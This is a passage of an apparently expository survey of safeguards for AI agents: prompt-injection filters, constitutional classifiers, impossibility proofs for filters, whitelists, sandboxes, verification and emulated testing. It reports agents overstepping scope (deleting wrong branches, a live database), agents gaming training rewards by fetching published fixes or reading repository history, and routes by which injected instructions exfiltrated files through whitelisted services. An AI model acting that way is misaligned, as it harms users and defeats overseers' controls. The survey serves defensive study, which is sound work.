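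A separate test by Trajectory Labs is weak evidence that the filter works. None of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without the filter, so it had almost nothing to stop. The testers had also designed the attacks against an older model.

### Checking effects instead of commands

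A command's text may not reveal its effects, so Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs the command before judging it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's container, runs the command in the original and records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. It condenses this record by about 99% and gives it to a judging model along with the user's request. If the judge approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

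On 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems. The researchers also built 102 tasks in which an apparently ordinary tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Caper let harm through in 7.8% of these, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for the existing systems. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper blocked only 1% of the safe versions, whereas filters that relied on text tended to block both versions or neither.

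Having a model predict a command's effects reduced harm but not false alarms, and only observing the effects reduced both. This is strong evidence that missing information, not just poor judgement, limits filters on tool calls. The comparison has weaknesses, since each system attempted each task only once and the researchers designed the second benchmark themselves.

Caper can undo changes inside the container but can't recall a message that has already left it. Wu and colleagues therefore disabled outside network access, which makes Caper depend on an environmental control. A model still gives the final verdict, and running a command once can't reveal everything it might do later.

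### Constitutional classifiers for harmful text

Researchers have tested text filters much more heavily. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers protect its models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to produce content it should refuse. The tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, from 2025, used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It refused 0.38% of production requests and added 23% to computing costs.

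Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that using separate classifiers for prompts and answers left a system vulnerable, because the answer classifier didn't see the prompt. A prompt can set up a code or metaphor that makes a harmful answer look innocent. They replaced the prompt classifier with one that reads both the prompt and the answer as the model writes it. This made disguises harder to use but raised the computing cost by half.

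To reduce computation, the final system starts with a linear probe. As the guarded model generates each token (a word or part of a word), it computes internal numbers called activations. The probe converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The probe's and classifier's errors overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers, so together they catch more harmful exchanges than either does alone.

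Cunningham and colleagues had people try to break each design. They counted a serious vulnerability whenever a single attack method got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
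| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is more certain than the gain in security. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the first design's rate they would have found about four, so the result is encouraging but could be partly luck. The designs also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some rounds. The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% is less striking because the older design, as rebuilt for this comparison, had a refusal rate of only 0.073% (first row of the table).

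In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, no one found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in that much detail. Expert testers outside the main programme did find such methods for the design in the third row, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

These results don't necessarily apply to an agent's actions. A classifier can learn to recognise instructions for making a weapon from the exchange, because they are dangerous whoever asks for them. But whether deleting a folder is harmful depends on what the user wants.

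### When the harmful instruction comes from the user

A filter that checks whether an agent's action fits the user's request works well if an attacker controls only a web page or a file. In Anthropic's exercise of February 2026, Claude Code sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker had written the user's request itself, so the harmful action fitted it. According to Anthropic, a human contractor given the same instructions would have followed them.

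A filter can avoid this weakness by refusing some actions whatever the user has requested. By August 2026, Anthropic had added such "hard denies" to auto mode, and they cover sending code or secrets to outside destinations. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier still has to recognise that a command would send secrets out, so it can miss some violations.

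### What Rice's theorem does and doesn't rule out

McCann argues that filters on an agent's behaviour must fail because of Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about properties of what programs do, such as "never deletes a file". No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do. Agents can write and run programs in general-purpose languages, so no filter can read arbitrary scripts and always predict correctly whether they would break a policy.

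This is true, but the limit is narrower than McCann's conclusion suggests. Rice's theorem concerns everything a program might do on any input, whereas a filter usually judges one proposed action. A request to send a named file to a named address isn't a program, and a simple rule can check the address. A request to run an unfamiliar script is closer to what the theorem covers. Even then, a filter could avoid missing any violations by blocking every script it couldn't verify, though it would also block a lot of useful work. The theorem also sets no minimum error rate for the scripts that agents actually write.

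Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real agents, because computers have limited memory and agents produce outputs of limited length. McCann accepts that the question is decidable in principle for bounded agents, but argues that checking every possibility would take far too long. Caper avoids much of the difficulty by running a command once and judging what happened, instead of predicting what it would do in every circumstance.

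McCann also concedes that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to content filters, because they check outputs one at a time. His case against them then depends on two serious objections that don't follow from the theorem. He claims that nobody can specify harm precisely in natural language and that attackers have got past every filter deployed at scale.

### Harm that no efficient filter can recognise

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits that do apply to individual prompts and outputs. Its proofs rely on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. Cryptographers believe such puzzles exist but haven't proved it.

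The main theorem concerns filters on prompts. For any source of varied, innocent prompts, there is some language model and some source of harmful prompts such that no filter can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The harmful prompts hide an instruction in a puzzle, and the model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't have time to solve it. The assumption about speed is realistic, since developers normally want a filter to use less computation than the model it guards.

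The theorem about outputs allows the filter to run longer than the model. For every model M, there is another model M′ with a similar running time, and a standard of harm, such that M′ produces harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from M's outputs. An oracle representing what happens in the real world determines which outputs are harmful, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it.

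These theorems show that no filtering method can be guaranteed to work for every possible model and every possible kind of harm, but filters may still work on the models people actually use. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their constructed models may behave in contrived ways, though they point out that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial have later led to real attacks.

The output theorem is especially far from practice. Its puzzle takes exponentially longer to open than the original model takes to run, so the harm appears only because the oracle can open the puzzle. By contrast, a shell command that wipes a folder must be in a form an ordinary computer can execute. The theorem is more relevant to outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complicated business plan that subtly disadvantages certain customers.

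Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internal workings can't ensure safety. The probe in Anthropic's newer classifiers has some of that access, so the conclusion doesn't apply to it, but nobody has proved that such access is enough to ensure safety.

### Harmful wholes made from harmless parts

Glukhov and colleagues prove a different limit on filters that check only the output. They assume that the model can encode its answer in any way the user asks, and that the user may know how to decode it. Any innocent-looking text could then be an encoded version of a forbidden one, so a filter that must block every text that could carry forbidden content has to block everything.

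The requirement is extremely strict because it treats a remote possibility of hidden content as certain. The proof also doesn't cover filters that read the prompt along with the output, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do. Encoding can also make the model less capable. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that disguised the text.

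Glukhov and colleagues describe a second problem, which reading the prompt doesn't solve. A person can divide a harmful project into harmless parts, request them in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. A filter that checks one conversation at a time may judge every part correctly and still not prevent the harmful result. In the worst case, even a model limited to two permitted answers could reveal a forbidden text one binary digit at a time, if nobody filtered the questions. So the few yes-or-no answers allowed in Babcock and colleagues' heavy containment would be safe only if their number stayed small.

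The method works only if the person knows how the parts fit together and gains something from having the model produce them. A model that supplies single letters, for example, doesn't help someone who must already know the whole text. With agents, though, the person may not have to assemble the parts. Glukhov and colleagues note that a tool could combine permitted outputs into a harmful action. The coding agent might copy a private file into a folder in one step and publish that folder in another. A filter that receives the whole session can connect these steps, but not if they happen in different sessions.

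Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with measures such as access controls. The strictest filter they consider permits only inputs and outputs from a preapproved list. This filter prevents unexpected outputs but makes the model much less useful, and the provider would still have to check that no combination of the approved items was harmful.

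## Action whitelisting: permitting only listed actions

Whitelisting suits actions better than text. An agent may need only a few tools and network addresses to do its job, but a list of preapproved outputs is too restrictive for most text, because people want answers that nobody has written in advance. Whoever writes an action whitelist has to foresee which actions will be useful and know what each of them can do, but doesn't have to foresee harmful actions.

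### The security principles behind a whitelist

Whitelists rest mainly on three of the eight principles for protecting stored information that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Least privilege means giving each program only the access its job requires. Fail-safe defaults means refusing access unless a rule grants it. Complete mediation means checking every access.

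Under least privilege, the coding agent has no access to the user's email, because fixing a bug doesn't require it. Refusal by default makes mistakes easier to notice. If the developers forget to list a tool the agent needs, the task fails and somebody reports it. With a list of forbidden tools, they may not discover that they left out a dangerous one until the agent has used it. Complete mediation, which means checking every access, is the hardest of these principles to satisfy, because if the agent can reach a file in two ways, the developers have to apply the same rule to both.

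*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) applies these principles by treating the language model as an untrusted user of a computer. The program that runs the agent corresponds to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which decides what each user may do. Pirch and colleagues argue that an agent's limits shouldn't depend on the model behaving well, just as a kernel's protections don't depend on users behaving well.

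One study tested attacks on four popular open-source agents, mostly in their default settings, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The attacks could make three of the agents fetch any web page. One of those three, IronClaw, has a list of permitted addresses for its tools, so the list can't have covered every route to the network.

### What a monitor can enforce

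Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and halting the program before it breaks a rule. Because the monitor has information only about what has happened so far, it can enforce a policy only if every violation happens at a definite step and nothing afterwards can repair it. Computer scientists call such a policy, for example "never edit a test file", a safety property.

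Schneider described these monitors as automata, simple machines that move between states. One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state that permits both actions. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to a second state, in which it halts the program if the program tries to send a message. An ordinary whitelist is a monitor with only one state, so it always permits or always blocks the same request, whatever has happened before.

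A monitor can't enforce "the agent eventually restores the backup", because the agent could always do it later. A deadline of 50 steps makes the failure detectable, but halting the agent at step 50 doesn't restore the backup. A monitor also can't exactly enforce a policy that an agent's messages reveal nothing about a secret, because that depends on what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different, and the monitor sees only one run. Developers can use a stricter rule instead, such as blocking all messages once the agent has read the secret, but that also blocks harmless ones.

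Sometimes a monitor also has to check what an action could lead to. Suppose a controller fills a 100-litre tank that must not overflow. Once opened, the valve stays open for three seconds and lets in up to two litres per second. Opening it at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but the tank may reach 101 litres before the valve can close.

Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues addressed this problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). A shield works backwards from the forbidden outcome and removes any action that could make it unavoidable. In the tank example, it would forbid opening the valve above 94 litres. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe. Unlike a reward penalty, a shield prevents misbehaviour during training too.

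The guarantee depends on a model of how the environment responds to each action. Engineers can write such a model for a water tank, but nobody has an adequate one for a shell, a large repository and the internet. Whitelists for language-model agents therefore usually check the next action, sometimes along with a record of earlier ones, without calculating what that action might lead to.

### A whitelist at four levels of detail

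*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* expresses an ordinary tool whitelist as a function that returns 0 for a permitted action and 1 for a violation:

π(agent, action) = 0 if the type of action is in Allowed(agent), and 1 otherwise

This function ignores the action's arguments, such as the name of the file to edit, and everything the agent did earlier. A more detailed list takes some of that into account. For the coding agent, the developers could write rules at four levels:

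| Level | Example rule | What it stops | Useful work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Permit reading and editing files, running the tests and installing packages | Sending email, changing a database, direct use of the shell | Running a debugger |
| Argument | Permit edits only in the source folder | Altering the test files | Correcting a test that is itself wrong |
| Destination | Permit connections only to the package index | Looking up the fix on the web, sending files to an unlisted address | Reading a library's online documentation |
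| History | Permit no connections after the agent has read a password file | Reading the passwords and then sending them out | Installing a missing library later in the same task |

A whitelist of tools is easy to write and check, but it is coarse. Permission to edit files covers both correcting one line and overwriting the whole project. Rules about a tool's arguments can separate some of these cases. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, lets a user share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion.

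Argument rules are also easier to get wrong. A link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so Anthropic advises working out which file a path refers to before checking that file against the list.

In the running example, the agent discovers only after its second test run that a library is missing. Under the history rule in the table, it couldn't download the library if it had already opened a password file while looking for the bug. The developers could avoid this by installing the libraries beforehand or having a person approve the download.

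### Why permitting a shell permits almost everything

A shell is only one entry on a whitelist, but it can start any program installed on the machine, including interpreters for general-purpose programming languages. An agent with a shell can therefore write a replacement for almost any tool the developers left off the list.

Allowing individual commands instead of the whole shell adds only limited protection, because many ordinary development commands run code from elsewhere. For example, package installers may run set-up scripts, and build tools follow instructions in the project's files.

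Even the tool-level list in the table has this weakness. It lets the agent edit source files and run the tests, which execute those files, so the agent can run any code that the machine can run. A limit on destinations still works, as long as the operating system or the network applies it to every process the tests start.

Pirch and colleagues recommend that agents change files, access the network and use credentials through narrow interfaces instead of unrestricted commands. That would suit an agent that books meetings, but a coding agent has to run code.

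*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking an agent's code before it runs. The agent writes each action as a short program in the language Scala, and the compiler checks it against the program that called the agent. The new code can use only the functions and data available where the agent was called, so these act as the whitelist. An optional part of the compiler also tracks which files and network connections the code may use.

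If any part of an action fails the check, none of it runs. In one example, the agent's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where a number is required. The compiler rejects the whole action, so the balance stays at 100. If the language checked for this error only while the code was running, the code would subtract the 50 before the error was caught.

On a web-research benchmark, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the model's programs, and the agent needed an average of 0.7 retries per question. On τ²-bench, which tests tool use, the agent solved 76.0% of 392 tasks, about as many as an ordinary agent. The checks therefore seem to have little effect on usefulness, at least for a capable model. But if the coding agent tests a project written in another language, the tests run code that this compiler hasn't checked.

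### When a permitted item does more than its author intended

People who whitelist a network address usually have one use for it in mind, but listing it can permit others. Claude Cowork has to call Anthropic's servers to work, so its whitelist permitted them. Someone outside the company reported that this access was enough to leak a user's files.

In the reported case, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the traffic through because its destination was on the list.

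Anthropic concluded that each entry on the list is better understood as granting a capability, because listing a domain permits everything the agent can do through it. The company had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It then added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying the machine's own session token. In effect, the rule now covers the account as well as the server, so the attacker's key no longer works.

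A longer whitelist gives an agent more capabilities. *Permission Denied* (2026), which evaluates coding agents in restricted environments, uses a fixed list of 205 domains based on the default for the web version of Claude Code. The list includes package registries, but also a Google address for managing rented virtual machines. An agent would normally need an account to do much there, but in Anthropic's case the attacker supplied the key along with the instructions.

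Developers can make whitelist entries narrower. The training system in *Avalon-M1* (2026) has a proxy that reads requests inside the encrypted connection, so its rules can specify a path on a server and a type of request. Such a rule could permit downloads from a site but refuse uploads. Narrower rules take more work to write, and the person writing them has to know how each service uses its paths and request types.

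### When permitted actions combine into a forbidden result

An agent that is allowed to read a database and send email can leak the database, even though neither permission looks wrong by itself. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that policies on what an agent may do must consider its path, the sequence of steps it has already taken.

The same problem can involve several agents. In one of the paper's examples, a financial firm keeps its advisory and trading staff apart so that traders don't learn about pending deals. An advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so the software can detect the breach only if it keeps a shared record of what each has read.

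To prevent leaks, the paper proposes rating the sensitivity of each data source and recording the highest rating the agent has accessed. If the agent then tries to send anything outside, the policy returns

highest rating accessed / highest possible rating

An agent that has read data rated 3 out of 5 scores 0.6. The software combines this score with those from other policies to estimate the chance that the action breaks at least one policy. If a second policy returns 0.2, the combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.2) = 0.68. The organisation decides which scores block the action or require a person's approval.

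These checks are fast because the software can keep a few running values instead of rereading the whole path. These values can include the highest rating so far, the number of steps and whether a person has given approval.

The paper treats the scores as probabilities, but there is no reason to think that sending something after reading data rated 3 out of 5 is a violation 60% of the time. The formula also treats the policies as independent, although two of them may depend on the same fact. A simple rule, such as "no external messages after reading data rated 3 or higher", is easier to justify and audit. The paper reports no experiments.

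History rules also depend on how finely the software divides the agent's work into steps. If a single script reads a file and sends it out, a monitor that logs only tool calls records one step, "run a script". It can't apply a rule against sending after reading, because neither action appears in its log. Permitting a shell therefore weakens history rules too, unless the operating system tracks what each process does.

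### When the agent can change the list

Pirch and colleagues also tested whether someone who could message an agent could get its configuration changed. This worked on two of the four agents, OpenClaw and IronClaw. It failed on NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container and prevents it from altering its own settings. Since OpenClaw and NemoClaw use the same underlying agent, the protection came from keeping the settings where the agent couldn't change them.

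Rules can also come from an attacker. Anthropic reports that three vulnerabilities in Claude Code, disclosed between mid-2025 and January 2026, allowed code to run before the user had consented to anything. In the simplest case, a downloaded repository contained its own settings file. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran a command specified in it before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic now delays reading such files until the user has agreed. A whitelist needs the same precaution if any of its rules can come with the material the agent works on.

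Another precaution is to let lower-ranking settings tighten the limits but not loosen them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code merges the refusals from all its settings files, so no file can remove a refusal that another has added. An agent that edits a project's settings therefore can't cancel a refusal that an administrator has set elsewhere. This protection covers only actions the administrator thought to refuse, so it doesn't replace refusal by default.

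### Human approval as a whitelist extended case by case

When an agent requests an action that isn't on the list, the software can prompt a person for approval instead of refusing. Approval adds an entry to the whitelist for one action, for a session or permanently. This makes a short list practical, because nobody has to foresee every useful action.

The weakness of asking users for permission is that they approve almost everything. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts. If the software saves approvals, one careless click becomes a standing permission. Pirch and colleagues describe the same problem with phone apps, whose users often grant more access than an app needs.

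Anthropic responded by permitting more actions in advance, within firmer limits. It added a sandbox in which Claude Code can read files, write inside the project folder and run most commands without asking, but has no network access by default. This reduced permission prompts by 84%.

Suppose both figures apply to the same 100 prompts, so that users would have refused about 7 and the sandbox removed 84. Even if all 7 were among the 84, users would have approved the other 77. Most of the removed prompts were therefore probably unnecessary interruptions, and removing them leaves people more attention for the remaining 16. These figures don't show whether people judged the remaining prompts any better.

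Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. This may be a sensible way to supervise a long task. But it relies on the person noticing a problem in time, and an interruption can't undo a message the agent has already sent.

Some people can't judge approval requests at all. Claude Cowork is for office workers, who often can't tell what a shell command would do, so Anthropic relies on fixed limits that an administrator sets. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that organisations with many agents get more requests than anyone can review properly. It treats approval as one step that a policy can require, so the policy must also specify when to ask and what the reviewer needs to know.

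*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that combines human approval with fixed rules. It runs agents in small virtual machines and asks a person before connecting to an unlisted domain. But it always refuses certain addresses, such as those of the host machine and of the services that hold a cloud machine's credentials, so a hurried approval can't open them.

### Network allowlists in training sandboxes

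Companies that train coding agents need network limits because the agents can earn rewards by finding a published solution. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest examples, DeepSeek's sandbox platform. A single unit of the platform runs about 3 million sandboxes a day.

For each task, DeepSeek's training software lists the domains or package mirrors (local copies of a package index) that the sandbox may contact. One task might have access to Python packages but not JavaScript packages, for example. A filter on each sandbox rejects traffic to any other address. The software can change the list during a task, since preparing the environment often requires more access than the agent needs.

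Agents still found answers through permitted services. Huang and colleagues report that some retrieved published code through a package service, and others installed newer releases of a library to look for the function they were supposed to write. *Avalon-M1* describes the same weakness in a public server for Go packages, which also supplies later versions of the repository the agent is meant to repair. In these cases too, a listed address allowed more than was intended. Huang and colleagues say their access controls solve only part of the problem.

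Replacing the live package index with a fixed copy could sometimes prevent an agent from downloading the published fix for the bug it was asked to solve. The system in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) can redirect package requests to an internal mirror or a selected snapshot. If the snapshot predates the fix, the agent can still install ordinary libraries but can't download the fix.

In Arctic-SWE, the training system that Liu and colleagues built, sandboxes can connect directly only to the training software and a package proxy. The settings that direct ordinary programs to the proxy are inside the sandbox, where the agent can delete them, so the network itself has to block all other traffic.

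Each sandbox also tests the block when it starts by trying to contact addresses that should be unreachable. If any address answers, the run fails. This is a sensible precaution because a sandbox labelled as isolated may not be. *Sandman* (2026), which describes another training sandbox, reports a check of six sandboxes labelled as having no outgoing access. All six could reach the internet. Only a modified version of the software that created the sandboxes installed the filter that blocks outgoing access.

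The block made nine of the 500 tasks (1.8%) in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified impossible to grade, because their tests needed the internet. That loss is small, but everyday programming probably needs the network more often than these tasks do.

A network whitelist can't stop an agent from finding an answer that is already inside the sandbox, such as a fix recorded in the repository's later history. In one training run without a countermeasure, the share of attempts in which the agent looked through that history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Liu and colleagues had to delete the later history before each task. They also learned to check that it was gone, because in an earlier run the deletion hadn't happened and nobody noticed for 240 steps.

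### Policy languages for agents

Several recent systems give developers a language for writing whitelist rules that a program can apply to each tool call. In AgentSpec, a rule specifies the event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. Progent's rules permit or forbid tool calls according to their arguments, and the rules can change during a task.

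CaMeL separates the user's request from untrusted material. One model, which reads only the request, writes a program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from web pages and files. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so a rule can forbid sending a private document to an address that came from an untrusted email. An instruction planted in the email can alter the data but can't add a tool call to the program.

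All three enforce their rules with ordinary code, but the rules could still be wrong, and the code could contain a bug.

### Proving that the whitelist holds for every action

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, address the second of these risks by proving mathematically that the program around the model enforces its policy. They compare this to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop by gravity if the operators lose control, whatever caused the failure. The proof similarly makes no assumption about the model.

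The proof assumes that the model can request any action at any time. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, the model is represented as a procedure with no body that may return any value of type Action, which covers every request the surrounding program can accept. The proof has to work for all of these values, so it doesn't depend on how the developers trained the model or what the model is trying to do.

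The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′), where s is the state of the surrounding program before a step, a is the action the model requests, e is the resulting external effect and s′ is the state afterwards. If the program refuses the request, e is an event with no external effect. Since the state can include a record of earlier events, Π can include rules that depend on those events as well as simple lists of permitted actions.

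Moon and Varshney then use two descriptions of the program. The specification is a simple version that shows what should happen, and the implementation is a detailed version that follows the real code. They first prove that the specification obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions. They then prove that the implementation refines the specification, which requires three conditions:

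1. The two start in corresponding states.
2. Whenever they are in corresponding states and the implementation responds to an action, the specification can respond to the same action with a corresponding effect and end in a corresponding state.
3. If the specification's step obeys the policy, so does the matching step of the implementation.

The guarantee follows by induction on the implementation's steps. The first condition covers the start, and the second ensures that each later step has a permitted counterpart in the specification. The third ensures that if the counterpart obeys the policy, the implementation's step does too. Every effect the implementation produces therefore obeys the policy, however long the agent runs.

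Suppose the coding agent may read files only in its repository, and the model outputs a request for a file elsewhere. Under the specification, the request has no effect. If a bug caused the implementation to open the file, that step would have no counterpart in the specification, so the second condition would fail and Dafny would reject the proof.

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework with four types of action. The policy lets an agent read only inside a chosen folder, call only whitelisted tools and take a limited number of steps. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. All the final proofs passed in four runs on two example agents, and each check took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

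A model that writes the specification may just describe what the code already does, including its bugs. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety properties. They also tested whether deliberately damaged proofs would fail.

These tests still missed one problem. When the model could see the code and the standard template had no suitable place for one of the agent's effects, the model left a field of the specification empty. The policy for that field was then true only because it had nothing to apply to. Similarly, a rule that every deleted file must be temporary is true if the specification never records deletions. Dafny accepted the proof, although that part of the agent's behaviour was effectively unmonitored.

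### What the proof depends on and leaves out

The guarantee requires every external effect available to the agent to pass through the checked interface, a condition that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. If the agent can open a network connection in some other way, the theorem doesn't cover that connection. It also doesn't cover operating system bugs, hardware faults or information that leaks through timing.

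Moon and Varshney recommend using both their method and sandboxing, but they rank their method higher because it gives a proof for every action rather than evidence from tests. The proof covers only effects that go through the interface. In practice, a sandbox often closes the other routes, so the proof then depends on a component that nobody has proved correct.

The condition is especially hard to meet for a coding agent. Suppose the interface has an action called "run the tests". The proof can guarantee that the program starts the tests only when the policy permits, but the tests run code that the agent may have written, and that code can do whatever the sandbox allows. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a general-purpose shell reduces the guarantee to whatever the shell permits, and conclude that developers should design narrow interfaces. The method has not been tested on frameworks with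 dozens of action types.

A correct proof also can't fix a bad policy. If Anthropic had verified Claude Cowork's original whitelist this way, the proof could have succeeded and the files would still have leaked, because the whitelist permitted the destination they were sent to.

Policies of this type can't describe some kinds of harm. The method covers conditions on actions, their arguments, their effects and the state of the program, so it can't determine whether a statement is true or a message is manipulative. A verified coding agent could stay inside its folder, use only permitted tools and still tell the user it had fixed a bug when it hadn't.

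## Ruan and colleagues: testing agents in emulated environments

Developers test an agent by giving it tasks and examining its behaviour, because a proof about the program around a model doesn't show what the model will do with the actions it is allowed. Testing with real tools takes a lot of preparation, and the agent's mistakes can cause real damage. Yangjun Ruan, Honghua Dong and colleagues proposed using a language model to emulate the tools. They described their system, ToolEmu, in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, released in 2023 and published in 2024.

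### How ToolEmu works

In ToolEmu, the user means no harm but leaves out information the agent needs. Each test case contains the user's request, a set of tools, and notes on the missing information and the harm that could result. The agent receives only the request and the tool descriptions.

Suppose a user asks the agent to free up disk space without specifying which files matter. The test would run as follows:

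1. The agent chooses a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder.
2. A language model called the emulator reads the tool's description, the call and the record of earlier steps. It then writes a result that the real tool might have returned, such as a list of files with their sizes and dates. No such folder exists.
3. The agent reads the result and chooses its next call, and the loop continues until the agent finishes.
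4. A language model acting as safety grader reads the whole record, along with the notes on possible harm, and scores it on a four-point scale.
5. Another grader scores how well the agent did what the user wanted.

An ordinary emulator might fill the folder with files that are obviously safe to delete, so even a careless agent would do no harm. Ruan and colleagues therefore added an adversarial emulator, which also receives the notes and steers the run towards the risk. In this example, it might put the only copy of a report among the large old files. The emulator still has to follow the tool's description, so it can't make a file-listing command delete files.

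### What Ruan and colleagues found

The benchmark had 144 test cases and 36 toolkits containing 311 tools, including tools for banking, email and a command line. Human judges examined the failures that ToolEmu flagged and considered 68.8% of them realistic. Ruan and colleagues tried to reproduce seven serious command-line failures on a real machine and succeeded with six. This took about eight hours, whereas the emulated versions took less than 15 minutes.

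The safest agent, based on GPT-4, failed in 23.9% of cases according to the automatic grader. If the 68.8% figure applied to this agent, about 16% of its runs would be genuine failures, plus any that the grader missed. With only 144 cases, a measured rate of 24% is compatible with a true rate of about 17% to 31% on similar tasks.

The safety requirements in that agent's prompt told it to consider risks and avoid causing harm. Without them, the same model failed in 39.4% of cases. The requirements therefore prevented roughly two in five of the flagged failures, and the agent's helpfulness score didn't fall.

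These scores are now history, because they describe models from 2023. The method is still relevant, and so is the problem of vague requests.

### How a vague request becomes a harmful action

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on requests to maintain software systems. Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 kinds of task based on documented incidents, software vulnerabilities or the known behaviour of tools. Each task comes in 32 versions, which differ in how clearly the request describes the action, how precisely it identifies the target and how far a mistake could spread. The environment and the correct action stay the same, so differences in behaviour come from the wording.

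One task is to delete a stale branch, an old line of development in a repository. The user names the exact branch in the clearest version, but in the vaguest gives only a description like "the old one", which fits several branches. The agent could ask which one the user means, but agents that acted on vague requests typically looked for a plausible candidate and went ahead without confirming it. In this task, they could delete a branch that somebody else still needs.

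In UnderspecBench, a program rather than a language model decides whether an action was safe. It compares the changes to the environment during the run with a handwritten list of what the agent should have changed. Deleting the wrong branch counts as a wrong target. Using a command that deletes more than necessary counts as exceeding the scope, even if it also deletes the intended branch. The table combines both under "overstepped".

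| Coding agent and model | Did only what the user intended | Overstepped | Stopped and asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

In the remaining runs, the agents mostly refused, only described a plan or stopped without a useful answer. Agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the configuration. DeepSeek-v4 almost always acted, so it had the highest number of both correct and harmful results. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would have ranked it first.

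The agents' behavior depended most on how precisely the request named its target, and much less on the possible damage. When the request named a unique target, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were fully correct, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest targets. Agents were almost as willing to act when the request concerned a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it concerned a contained one (65.5%).

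The program around the model also affected how often it asked for clarification. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user, though they didn't test that explanation separately.

The harm also depended on what the task gave agents access to. Agents exceeded the scope in at most 37.6% of runs when the task was to change a single object, such as a file or branch. The rate was 59.8% when they controlled deployments and network traffic, and 77.2% when they managed infrastructure and alerts. Changes to these shared systems can easily affect more than the named target.

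These rates don't predict how often agents cause accidents in real use. The agents ran without asking for permission, the models were not the strongest available in 2026, and many of the requests were vaguer than a careful user would write. But agents do make these mistakes outside tests. In the PocketOS incident of 2026, an agent reportedly working on a company's test system deleted the company's live database and the backups.

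### How much written rules help

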